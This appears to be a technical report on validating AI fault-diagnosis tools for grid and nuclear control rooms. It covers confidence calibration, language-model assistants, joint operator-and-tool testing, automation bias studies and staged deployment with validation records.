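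"Knowledge limits" is one of the four principles of explainable AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tirupati and Fu (2025), in *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, present the principles for the Texas grid and summarise this one as requiring AI to recognise when it lacks enough confidence or data. An "unknown" answer signals that operators should rely on their own diagnosis and general procedures. The objection is that operators lose the tool's help during the strangest events, and will ignore the tool if "unknown" appears too often.

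An "unknown" result can still give the operator a place to start, as in "Abnormal, no known fault fits, steam pressure changed first." The screen should also distinguish an unknown fault from no fault, missing data and a tool that has stopped working, because each calls for a different response. Engineers can choose the threshold for "unknown" by leaving whole fault types out of training and checking how often the model labels them as known faults. They also need to count how often it returns "unknown" for faults it should recognise.

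### Calibrating and showing confidence

Confidence is calibrated if the figure matches how often the model is right. Of all the diagnoses shown at 80%, about 80% should be correct. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, adjusts the model's raw scores before converting them to percentages:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score for fault *i*, pᵢ is its confidence, and the sum runs over all faults. Engineers choose T using labelled cases that the model was not trained on. Suppose three faults have scores of 4, 2 and 1. With T = 1, the confidences are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The order stays the same, so the model names the same fault with less confidence.

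Checking calibration takes many cases. If the model was right in 18 of 20 diagnoses shown with about 90% confidence, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 68% to 99%. Calibration also describes an average over past events, so a well-calibrated model can still give a meaningless figure for a single event if its input is wrong, as with the 78% in the feedwater example. The software should withhold the figure when an important sensor is suspect.

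A confidence figure such as 78.3% looks more precise than the evidence usually allows. "Right in 18 of 20 similar cases" also shows the operator how much evidence there is, provided that engineers have defined "similar" in advance. Colours are quicker to read but easy to misinterpret. In Cho and Lee's design, red on the plant diagram means a large contribution to the diagnosis, but an operator could take it to mean damage. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) report in *Trustworthiness and Trust* that they are running experiments on how colour-coded confidence affects operators' behaviour, trust and eye movements.

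Combining several models raises a similar problem. Walker and colleagues added two voting methods to VIPER. Hard voting counts each model's answer, while soft voting averages their probabilities. Suppose two models each give a 51% probability that a component is fouled, and a third gives 5%. Hard voting reports fouling by two votes to one, but soft voting gives an average of 36% and reports "healthy". An operator who sees only one result would not know that the models disagree. The screen should show whether the models agree, though agreement is weak evidence if they all learned from the same data.

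### Recommendations with regulatory clauses

*An Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Approach for Reliability and Regulation-Aware Decision Support* (Pérez-Rosero, Pineda-Quintero and colleagues, 2025) describes CRITAIR, a system developed with a Colombian electricity distributor that links its recommendations to technical regulations. Its model was trained to estimate SAIFI, the average number of interruptions per customer. A utility calculates SAIFI by adding up the customers affected by each interruption and dividing by its total number of customers, so interruptions that affect 2,000 and 500 of 10,000 customers give a value of 0.25.

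When a user selects a past interruption, CRITAIR lists the equipment downstream of the protective device that operated. Its model estimates each item's contribution to SAIFI, and the software treats the top three as the most likely causes. CRITAIR isn't a fault classifier either, and its ranking is a weak basis for a diagnosis. A large contribution means that an interruption affected many customers, which doesn't show that a particular transformer or switch failed.

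A language model then searches Colombian electrical regulations and the company's own standards for clauses relevant to those items. It produces recommendations with citations and a graph of the steps that led to them. Each part of the graph stores the source, document version and section, so an engineer can check the wording. If the search does not find enough corroboration, the system switches to an "insufficient-evidence mode". A fault diagnosis screen could usefully adopt both features.

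A diagnosis can cite a clause correctly and still draw a poor inference from it. In one example, the system compares an air temperature of 14.1°C with the permitted operating range of a switch. That temperature is mild for outdoor equipment, so the clause does little to explain an outage. In another, the system recommends a particular level of water protection because rain was recorded. The clause can establish what protection the equipment needs, but someone has to inspect the equipment to find out whether water got in.

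Pérez-Rosero and colleagues tested several language models on 53 tasks, including 19 questions about technical standards. On those 19, the best model had a median score of 0.757 out of 1 on a measure of similarity to reference answers. The researchers interpret one component of this measure as the ability to avoid inventing regulations. But two sentences can be very similar even if one says equipment must meet a standard and the other says it need not, so an engineer has to read the clause itself to tell which is right.

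### Language-model assistants

Language models can save operators from searching through several programs, as Choi and colleagues propose for eGridGPT, a platform under development at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. An operator could ask for a stability study in ordinary language, and the software would collect the files, run the analysis and display the results. The display would change with the question or alarm, so operators would no longer have to remember where the data is. But software that selects the relevant data can also leave out a reading that contradicts its answer, so alarms and key measurements should stay in fixed places.

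Choi and colleagues propose checking the AI's answers with a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that uses live measurements. This works well for testing whether a proposed switching action would overload another line. It is less reliable for checking a diagnosis, because a faulty sensor could cause errors in both the language model's answer and the simulation.

Yamani and colleagues describe extending VIPER with a chat interface that would let operators ask about the plant's current state. Walker and colleagues had already built language models into VIPER by September 2024, so that users unfamiliar with machine learning could ask about diagnoses, data and work orders. The main risk is that a language model invents information, which may lead operators to the wrong conclusion if they miss it or make them stop trusting the tool if they notice it.

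One defence is to have the model retrieve relevant documents and answer from them. A poster from Idaho National Laboratory describes such a chatbot for VIPER, with a tool that checks its statements. Walker and colleagues also score statements against source text and shade each one according to its score. Such checks can catch a sentence that contradicts the manual, but they would miss "a falling level indicates loss of feedwater", which a manual may well support even though it is wrong in the sensor example.

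Another approach limits the language model to explaining a diagnosis made by other software. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) combines a language model with PRO-AID, which diagnoses faults from plant data and physical models of the components. According to a press release quoted in Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, an intermediate program restricts what the language model can produce and eliminates invented information. Even so, the explanation is limited by the quality of the diagnosis and the data behind it.

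Operators therefore need a link from each statement to data they can open.

| Statement | What the link should open |
|---|---|
| "The water level is falling" | The trend from that sensor and the other three |
| "The feedwater procedure applies" | Its entry conditions, with current readings and the original text |
| "This resembles last year's pump failure" | Both recordings and the repair report |
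| "Loss of feedwater is the likely cause" | The readings for and against it, with a label marking the statement as an inference |

The link has to lead to original evidence, because a second summary may repeat the first one's mistake. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes a nuclear diagnostic system whose language model answers questions using a map of how plant functions depend on each other. The software builds this map from plant documents, with over 90% accuracy for important logical relations. If a relation in the map is wrong, an engineer could find the mistake by following a link to the plant document, whereas a link to the map would only show the same mistake again.

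Links also take time to open, and a statement may look reliable just because it has them. During an urgent event, the assistant should give one or two short statements and place the most important reading beside them. Longer answers suit maintenance engineers, who have time to check them.

The system should also save the readings that the model used, with their times, and each link should show them beside the current values. When data change every few seconds, a link that shows only live values could display a normal reading by the time an engineer investigates why the operator accepted the diagnosis. Tirupati and Fu list reproducibility and traceability among the requirements for software on the Texas grid.

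## Testing the operator and the tool together

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong in 5% of cases and operators check every diagnosis. They would catch 80% of the model's errors if they judged each case independently, but they catch only 40% after seeing the model's answer. They also reject 3% of its correct diagnoses. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 50 errors. Operators who see its answers miss 30 of these, compared with 10 if they judged independently, and reject about 29 of the 950 correct diagnoses.

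| | Operator sees the model's answer first | Operator judges independently |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the operator catches | 20 | 40 |
| Errors that remain | 30 | 10 |
| Correct diagnoses the operator rejects | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Final errors | 58.5 (5.85%) | 38.5 (3.85%) |

An operator who sees the answer first makes the result worse than the model's own 5%. The same operator, judging independently, would improve it. In general,

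final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Here *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that operators catch, and *r* is the share of its correct diagnoses that they reject. With these figures, operators have to catch more than 57% of the errors to make up for the correct diagnoses they reject. A more accurate model raises that threshold. If the model were wrong in only 1% of cases, rejecting 3% of its correct diagnoses would add more errors than operators could remove.

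The formula assumes that an operator who catches an error then finds the right diagnosis, and it weights all errors equally. On a grid, re-energising a line that still has a fault is much worse than sending a crew to a healthy one, so a utility might accept more errors overall to avoid a few dangerous ones. The utility still needs to know *c* and *r*, and it cannot measure them by testing the model alone. A joint test measures the decisions operators make with the tool, including when the tool is wrong.

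### Setting up a joint test

Operators should work through realistic scenarios on a simulator, with the usual alarms, interruptions and time limits. The utility should assign them at random to at least three groups: one without the tool, one that sees its diagnosis but no explanation, and one that sees both. Comparing the first and second groups shows whether the tool helps, and comparing the second and third shows whether the explanation helps. A fourth group could record its own diagnosis before seeing the tool's.

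If there are too few operators for separate groups, each operator can work under every condition, with different cases in each. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, gave each participant 12 cases: three without AI, three with information the AI had gathered, and six with that information and a recommendation.

The wrong diagnoses used in the test should be ones the model made during validation, shown with its original explanations. Errors that an engineer invents may be too easy to spot. The test should also include faults that the tool misses, because an operator who sees no alarm has no diagnosis to reject.

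At a realistic error rate of 5%, an operator would see one wrong diagnosis in 20 cases, and the test would take far too long. But if the tool made too many errors, operators would stop trusting it. The medical experiment used a simulated AI that was right in 75% of cases. It warned participants that the AI could make mistakes, but didn't tell them how often.

A utility can correct for the extra errors by putting the measured *c* and *r* into the formula with the model's real error rate, but it can't correct for their effect on the operators' behaviour. Operators who see an error in one case out of four probably stay more alert than those who see one in 20, so the test is likely to overestimate how many errors operators would catch in service.

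The test also needs enough cases of each kind. Suppose 12 operators each see five wrong diagnoses and accept 24 of the 60. If all 60 judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error around the 40% acceptance rate would be 12 percentage points. But some operators are more trusting than others, so one operator's answers tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 60 judgements are equivalent to only about 27 independent ones, and the margin grows to 18 points. Adding operators therefore helps more than giving each one more cases.

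The test needs even more correct diagnoses, because operators seldom reject them. If the same 12 operators see 15 correct diagnoses each and reject 5 of the 180, the true rejection rate could be from about 1% to 6%, even if the judgements are independent. In the opening example, the final error rate would then be between about 4% and 9%, so the utility still wouldn't know whether the operators' check did more good than harm.

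### Justified and unjustified reliance

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong predictions that people accept. Under-reliance is the failure to accept a correct prediction. In the opening example, over-reliance is 60% and under-reliance is 3%. These measures are easy to collect, but they do not show whether the tool changed anyone's mind, because an operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis might have reached the same conclusion alone.

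Two other measures compare people's answers before and after they see the tool's advice.

| Measure | Cases it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | The person is wrong at first and the tool is right | Share in which the person switches to the right answer |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | The person is right at first and the tool is wrong | Share in which the person keeps the right answer |

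Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures justified reliance on the tool, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures justified reliance on oneself. When the tool's advice is wrong, 1 minus RSR is the share of initially correct answers that people abandoned to follow it. Someone who accepts all the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignores it has the opposite scores, so neither score means much without the other.

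*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) applies these measures to industrial fault diagnosis, but with a language model instead of an operator making the final decision. In 295 cases from a simulated chemical plant, the language model's first answer was wrong and a specialist diagnostic tool was right. The model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of these cases, giving a RAIR of 0.53. In another 99 cases, the model was right at first and the tool was wrong, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 15, giving an RSR of 0.85. The model made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, and testing only for over-reliance would have missed this.

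RAIR and RSR require people to answer before they see the advice, which may make them more independent than they would be in a control room where the diagnosis appears at once. A utility that uses these measures should therefore include a group that gives only a final answer.

### Simulated plants and good advice

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested 47 graduate students of chemical engineering on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Both groups had on-screen procedures for each alarm. One group also had an AI panel that identified the root cause of a developing failure, sometimes before the alarm, and recommended steps and exact control settings. Participants dealt with a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen valve and a failed temperature controller that led to a flood of alarms.

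The students with AI support reacted and recovered faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups.

The paper is inconsistent about situational awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Its abstract reports an increase, but its detailed comparison shows lower scores for the supported group, and its introduction warns of reduced awareness and over-reliance. The group sizes it gives, 23 and 25, also add up to 48 instead of 47. The lower scores make weaker awareness a reasonable concern. Over-reliance is only a possibility, because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and did not test wrong ones, so a student who followed every suggestion without thinking would have done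 very well.

Some participants had the opposite problem. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that many people with the AI panel preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures. Some used the AI only when short of time. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and gave up on the AI. The comparison was part of a larger experiment, described in the team's *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), which divided 92 people, mostly master's students, equally among four set-ups, two of which used paper procedures.

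The experiment also revealed problems that testing the model's accuracy could not have revealed. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them focused on it alone.

Abbas and colleagues also summarise a 2012 experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues tested a tool that helps nuclear operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and they had to pass a qualification test first. With the tool, they made 25% fewer errors, took 25% less time and improved their decision accuracy by 18%. These averages are encouraging, but they don't show what the students did when the tool was wrong.

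### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers in other fields have tested wrong advice directly. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed 10 patients' records and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Some cases came with no AI help, while others included a predicted chance of an emergency, highlighted notes on the relevant data, or both.

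Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. The most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100%, which presumably means participants became more worried about stable patients than about those in danger. The notes had very little influence, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction.

Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI advice. For a power line, mediocre advice might give the right type of fault but the wrong section. Operators could find such an error harder to catch than an absurd one, because most of the evidence would fit the diagnosis.

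In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with experience of AI checked alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. All saw the same 20 alerts. The detector had classified 14 of them correctly and six wrongly. One group saw only the detector's verdict, another could also explore its explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same explanations.

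| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Final accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Both kinds of explanation seem to have improved accuracy, but anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. The chat group scored barely higher, and its members kept only 11% of their correct answers when the detector disagreed. Average trust ratings were almost the same, at 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the difference in RSR.

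That difference needs confirmation. Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether the three groups differed overall. Their test statistics for reliance also look too large for 57 people with such widely spread scores, possibly because the analysis treated several results from each person as independent. Every group had the detector, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without it.

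### A correct verdict with a misleading explanation

An explanation can cause errors even when the diagnosis is right. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) reports two experiments, each with 30 people from a university's pool of volunteers. Participants looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds, each with 81 bars, while the researchers tracked their eye movements. They first saw a simulated AI's diagnosis of whether the mould contained a fault. In half of each experiment, a red box also marked the fault's supposed location.

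The table gives the share of wrong decisions in the second experiment, which used only faults that were hard to see. Each person judged 150 moulds with boxes and 150 without, and had five seconds per mould.

| What the AI did | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault, and any box was in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Detected the fault, but any box was in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
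| Missed the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Reported a fault that wasn't there | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly reported no fault | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. When the box was in the wrong place, many people looked there, saw a perfect bar and decided the whole mould was fine, although the AI had correctly flagged it as faulty. They spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box. They looked at the real fault in only 54% of these pictures, instead of 75%.

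Overall, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because correct boxes were much more common than misplaced ones. A company that looked only at the average would have approved the explanations without noticing that misplaced boxes nearly doubled the error rate. The first experiment, which mixed easy and hard faults, had the same pattern but smaller effects.

Inspecting chocolate takes far less knowledge than diagnosing a grid fault. Still, an engineer who checks the highlighted part of a waveform could make the same mistake, finding nothing unusual there and missing the fault elsewhere. A joint test should therefore include correct diagnoses with misleading explanations, as well as wrong diagnoses.

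### Very few trials with licensed operators

None of these experiments involved licensed grid or nuclear operators. The few trials that did were small, and the clearest result long predates modern machine learning. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, in which nuclear plant operators on a full simulator made better diagnoses with an expert system than without one.

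More recent trials in the United States used the Computerized Operator Support System (COSS), an experimental aid that works with the PRO-AID diagnostic software. *Computerized operator support system and human performance in the control room* reports an assessment with two licensed reactor crews, and a report from Idaho National Laboratory covers two studies with three crews. The laboratory's *Staying Ahead of the Curve* (2024) describes a workshop where operators from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona tried the prototype in real time. Such trials help improve a design, but three crews are too few to estimate how often operators accept a wrong diagnosis.

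There is even less evidence for grids, where AI decision support in control rooms is still at an early stage, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. TenneT's evaluation included all eight users of its planning tool, but no cases of bad advice. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) applied a method for measuring experts' trust and workload when they use a machine-learning assistant for contingency analysis, which predicts what would happen if a line or generator failed. The European project AI4REALNET has drawn up test protocols with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects.

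No published trial appears to have measured how often licensed grid or nuclear operators accept wrong diagnoses from a machine-learning model. A utility that assumes a particular figure is therefore relying on studies of students, online workers or other professions.

Students can stand in for operators in some tasks. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a US nuclear regulator report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, cites earlier work in which novices performed similarly to operators, with a similar workload, on tasks that depend on simple rules and skills. The facility's tasks include noticing a change, checking a reading and operating a control. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault depends much more on knowing how the plant works, so this finding is only weak evidence that students can replace operators in tests of diagnosis. Students can help find problems such as a confusing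 button, but testing whether experienced operators would notice a wrong diagnosis requires experienced operators.

The same report gives a reason to measure workload instead of assuming that automation reduces it. In two simulator studies, Watkins and colleagues compared automation that acts only after the operator agrees with automation that acts unless the operator objects. The second kind sometimes sped up responses but did not consistently reduce workload, and increased it in some of the simpler tasks. People who expected automation to be perfect had higher workloads and performed less consistently.

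Utilities could get more data from licensed operators by adding wrong diagnoses to their existing simulator training sessions. The US nuclear regulator already collects performance data from such sessions. Utilities with similar control rooms could also pool their results, since few have enough operators to run a conclusive trial alone.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that automation bias is a problem of people and organisations, not a failure of AI models. Stein writes about engineers who use AI to review nuclear safety documents over months, but draws on evidence from faster work. In one study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice did not produce a statistically significant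 improvement, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level.

Experience offers some protection, but not enough. Stein describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot missile system trusted its automatic classification and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. A later analysis put much of the blame on training and organisational culture.

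A reliable tool can also make people careless over time. If checking almost never reveals an error, staff come to see it as wasted effort and may no longer be checking when an important error occurs. Stein acknowledges little direct evidence for this from nuclear review, where large-scale use of AI is still limited, so this part of the argument is a prediction.

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a more hopeful account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. They tested this with 731 online workers who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI's route appeared on the maze. If its answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

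Showing the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because people had to trace them step by step. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

These results make it unlikely that over-reliance is inevitable, but mazes are an unusually favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A diagnostic tool can be wrong while its explanation looks sound, as with the faulty water-level sensor that seemed to indicate a loss of feedwater. Putting the readings from all four sensors side by side would make that error easy to check, but adding more detail about the model's reasoning would not.

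In the chocolate experiment, the red box was very easy to check and helped people dismiss false alarms a second faster without making more errors. But it also discouraged them from looking elsewhere. An easy check protects against the errors it makes visible but can increase others, so a utility has to test for each kind of error separately.

The two accounts are compatible, because an organisation largely determines how burdensome checking is for its staff and what they gain from it. If managers question every diagnosis that an operator rejects but never one that an operator accepts, accepting is easier. A utility can change this by allowing time for checks and treating a well-reasoned rejection as good work even when the tool turns out to be right.

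### Remedies that a joint test can compare

For conclusions that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an opinion before seeing the AI's. This should help preserve the independent judgement in the opening example, but there is limited evidence that it works better than other arrangements. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared giving doctors AI input after their own reasoning with giving it during that reasoning, but only five junior specialists took part. Accuracy improved substantially either way. After seeing the AI's output, the doctors corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial wrong diagnoses, though they sometimes also replaced correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

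Forcing people to think before they accept an answer can also backfire. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures such as a compulsory wait reduced reliance on both wrong and correct predictions. Suppose a similar measure raised the share of errors that operators catch from 40% to 60% and the share of correct diagnoses they reject from 3% to 5%. In the opening example, the final error rate would rise from 5.85% to 6.75%.

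Training works better when people experience failures than when they only hear about them. Stein reports that aviation training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Regular practice without the tool would help operators keep their own skills. In the experiments Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable were less likely both to follow wrong advice and to overlook what the automation missed. Simply complying with a procedure did not give the same protection.

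A single joint test can compare these measures only over a few hours or days. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments on how people's decisions change as they keep using an algorithm. A utility can do this most simply by repeating the test with new cases after several months of use. If operators caught 80% of wrong diagnoses at acceptance but catch only 50% a year later, the original result is out of date, even if the model hasn't changed.

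## Putting the tool into service and keeping its validation current

A joint test covers one version of a tool, used by one group of operators on the network as it was at the time. Once the tool is in service, the model, the staff and the network all change. A utility therefore has to decide how much authority to give the tool at first, what evidence would justify giving it more, and when to take authority away.

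### From shadow operation to automatic action

Fault-detection tools usually start with very little authority. Idaho National Laboratory expects them to serve mainly as passive tools for the first few years, according to its technology guide *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (2026; "SI" means super intelligence, another name for AI). Conventional protection will continue to clear severe faults independently. Having a person review the tool's output loses some of its speed, but letting the tool trip breakers by itself would require far more evidence and testing.

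A passive tool may still show its diagnoses to operators. Shadow operation is stricter, because the tool runs on live data but does not influence operation. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the same laboratory on transmission and distribution, recommends running a tool in parallel with human decisions for some months, then having operators approve its recommendations one by one, and finally allowing automatic action for specific functions only. The table adds a separate stage for advice and suggests conditions for moving from each stage to the next.

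| Stage | What the tool may do | Evidence needed to enter | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Store diagnoses that operators cannot see | Good results on past recordings, and proof that the tool cannot send commands | The data feed fails, or the tool slows other systems |
| Advice | Show operators a diagnosis and the evidence for it | Acceptable miss and false alarm rates for each fault type, and a successful joint test | An audit finds too many errors, or operators catch fewer of them in a repeat test |
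| Action with approval | Prepare a switching step for an operator to approve | Audited advice from service, and simulator trials with wrong proposals | Operators approve a dangerous step, or approve steps faster than they could check them |
| Limited automatic action | Carry out one defined action within fixed limits | Tests of that action with inserted faults, an analysis of its worst error, and a working fallback | The tool exceeds its limits, or staff fail a drill without it |

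Shadow operation measures a tool's false alarm rate much faster than its miss rate. At the utility with 10,000 events and 50 faults a year, a tool with a 2% false alarm rate would raise about 50 false alarms in three months, enough to place the true rate between roughly 1.5% and 2.6%. Only about 12 faults would occur in that time. Even if the tool caught all of them, its miss rate could be as high as 22%, so the utility also needs to test the tool with inserted faults.

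Analysts need to compare the stored diagnoses with what happened on the grid. Slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory show a platform at the utility Southern California Edison that puts waveform anomalies, equipment operations and outages on one timeline. Analysts can use such a timeline to find outages the tool missed and alarms with no matching event.

Hiding the output can be dangerous if the tool detects a live conductor on the ground. An engineer outside the control room should therefore read the most serious alerts and pass on any that need action. The analyst can then mark those cases as influenced by the tool.

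Predictions of future failures are harder to check, because if a crew replaces a transformer that the tool flagged, nobody can observe whether it would have failed. Stewart and colleagues cite a report that an AI system at Entergy Louisiana, which predicts transformer failures among other things, prevented 536 outages. Such a figure depends on assumptions about what would have happened without the system. Opening the replaced equipment or carrying out other inspections can provide better evidence. *Pre-Fix System and Operational Learning*, a report by the British network company National Grid on a project to find faults before they cause outages, lists helicopter surveys, running equipment to failure, and mapping partial discharges (small sparks within insulation) among its verification methods.

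Stewart and colleagues suggest that a tool might be allowed to act automatically if 99% of its recommendations in the pilot were correct. A single percentage is a poor criterion, and this one leaves out faults for which the tool made no recommendation. The utility should set separate limits for misses, false alarms and the few errors that could injure someone.

The first automatic action should be one whose worst error the utility can tolerate. In the storm example, the utility might let the tool stop a line from being re-energised when it classifies the line as still faulty. If the tool is wrong, customers wait longer for power, which can be serious for a hospital, but an operator can override the block. If the tool could re-energise the line itself, an error might send current through the fallen tree again and start a fire.

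Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, makes a similar argument for nuclear plants. Engineers can test a learned controller for its intended use if they limit its inputs and outputs, and separate conventional safety systems can protect the plant if the controller fails. The safety case may then rest on those systems instead of the AI. Bye also warns of hidden links between offline tools and live operation. For example, a maintenance tool can become a control-room adviser without a formal decision if staff start forwarding its alerts to operators.

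Stewart and colleagues recommend simple rules to block AI advice that would violate the grid's limits, and suggest relaxing such checks as trust increases. But operators can come to trust a tool because the rules have been stopping its errors. A record of what the rules blocked would be a better basis for deciding whether to relax them.

Withdrawing a tool also carries risks. The same report rates the consequences of having no AI for fault detection as high, partly because manual work may not keep up during widespread events. Where possible, the utility should therefore withdraw only the affected part, such as advice on one line or one type of fault. It should also set the conditions for withdrawal before the tool enters service, when managers have less reason to defend it.

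### A deployment in Southern California

Southern California Edison built a fault-detection system, AWARE, which analyses voltages and currents from recorders at substations. It looks for early signs of trouble, such as a loose connector or a failing capacitor, and estimates the fault's type and location. Engineers monitor the system and share its findings with field crews through dashboards, so it is at the advice stage.

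According to T&D World's *SCE Accelerates Fault Detection with the Power of AI*, AWARE located problems within the "immediate vicinity" 80% of the time in its pilot phase, when it had smart meter data. Southern California Edison's *New Technology Improves Grid Reliability* puts the figure at more than 80% and reports that the tool is in use at several locations. Neither article gives the number of cases, the distance that counts as the immediate vicinity, or the miss and false-alarm rates. An 80% success rate could save crews a lot of searching, since they can find the exact damage once they are nearby, but it would not justify letting the tool operate a breaker.

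The utility is also testing a tool from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) that detects electrical arcing, which can start wildfires without drawing enough current to trip a breaker. ORNL's *New AI-enhanced tools detect electrical arcing, reduce wildfires* reports that researchers first tried the tool on a small set of utility data and are now checking it against five years of field data. They will then test it on a demonstration circuit before the utility adds it to its data platform.

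ORNL reports a strong correlation between the tool's detections and the utility's outage records. This is useful evidence about how well the tool detects faults that cause outages, but an arc that doesn't trip any protective device may leave no outage record. The demonstration circuit could provide better evidence if engineers create arcs there at known times and places.

### What the validation record should contain

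Whenever a utility gives a tool more authority, it should record the reasons in enough detail for an outsider to check them. Stewart and colleagues recommend documenting the test scenarios, the results and any limitations. The table shows what a fuller record might contain for an invented tool.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, its alarm threshold and the software that filters its input |
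| Permitted use | Advice on fault type, but not on whether to re-energise a line |
| Data period | March 2025 to February 2026, including two major storms |
| Equipment covered | 14 overhead lines with recorders at both ends |
| Results | 61 of 62 faults detected; 41 false alarms in 2,050 fault-free events |
| Reviewers | Two protection engineers and an operator, none of whom helped to build the tool |
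| Disagreements | Nine events; crew reports settled five, and four remain undecided |
| Untested conditions | Conductors on dry ground; faults while the new solar plant is running |
| Remaining risk accepted by | The head of system operation, with name, date and reasons |
| Next review | February 2027, or earlier if the equipment, network, model or mix of faults changes |

The version entry has to cover every component from the sensor to the screen. If it recorded only the model's version number, changes like the new image-resizing software that impaired Kauffmann and colleagues' defect detector would not show up.

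Operators need the list of untested conditions most. If nobody has tested the tool with the solar plant running, the screen should display a warning beside the diagnosis whenever the plant is running.

The person who accepts the remaining risk should have the authority to refuse and should not be the tool's developer or supplier. Requiring that person's signature ensures that somebody with authority has considered what the tests left out, but it does not settle who is liable if the tool fails. Stewart and colleagues note that when an AI device causes a grid event, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable.

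### Changes that void a validation

A change may void all or part of the validation. The table lists the usual changes and a reasonable amount of rechecking for each.

| Change | How to detect it | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment | Work orders and applications to connect to the grid | Simulated faults with the equipment on and off, then shadow operation on affected lines |
| Changed network layout | Switch positions and updates to the grid model | Fault location and line identification in each layout that operators will use |
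| Replaced sensors or recorders | The instrument register, and comparison with nearby readings | Old and new devices side by side, then stored test cases altered to match the new device |
| Retraining | An automatic check of the installed version | All stored test cases and a set of new ones, plus a joint test if the kinds of error have changed |
| Different mix of faults | Regular counts from investigated events | Overall error rates, and any fault type that has become more common |

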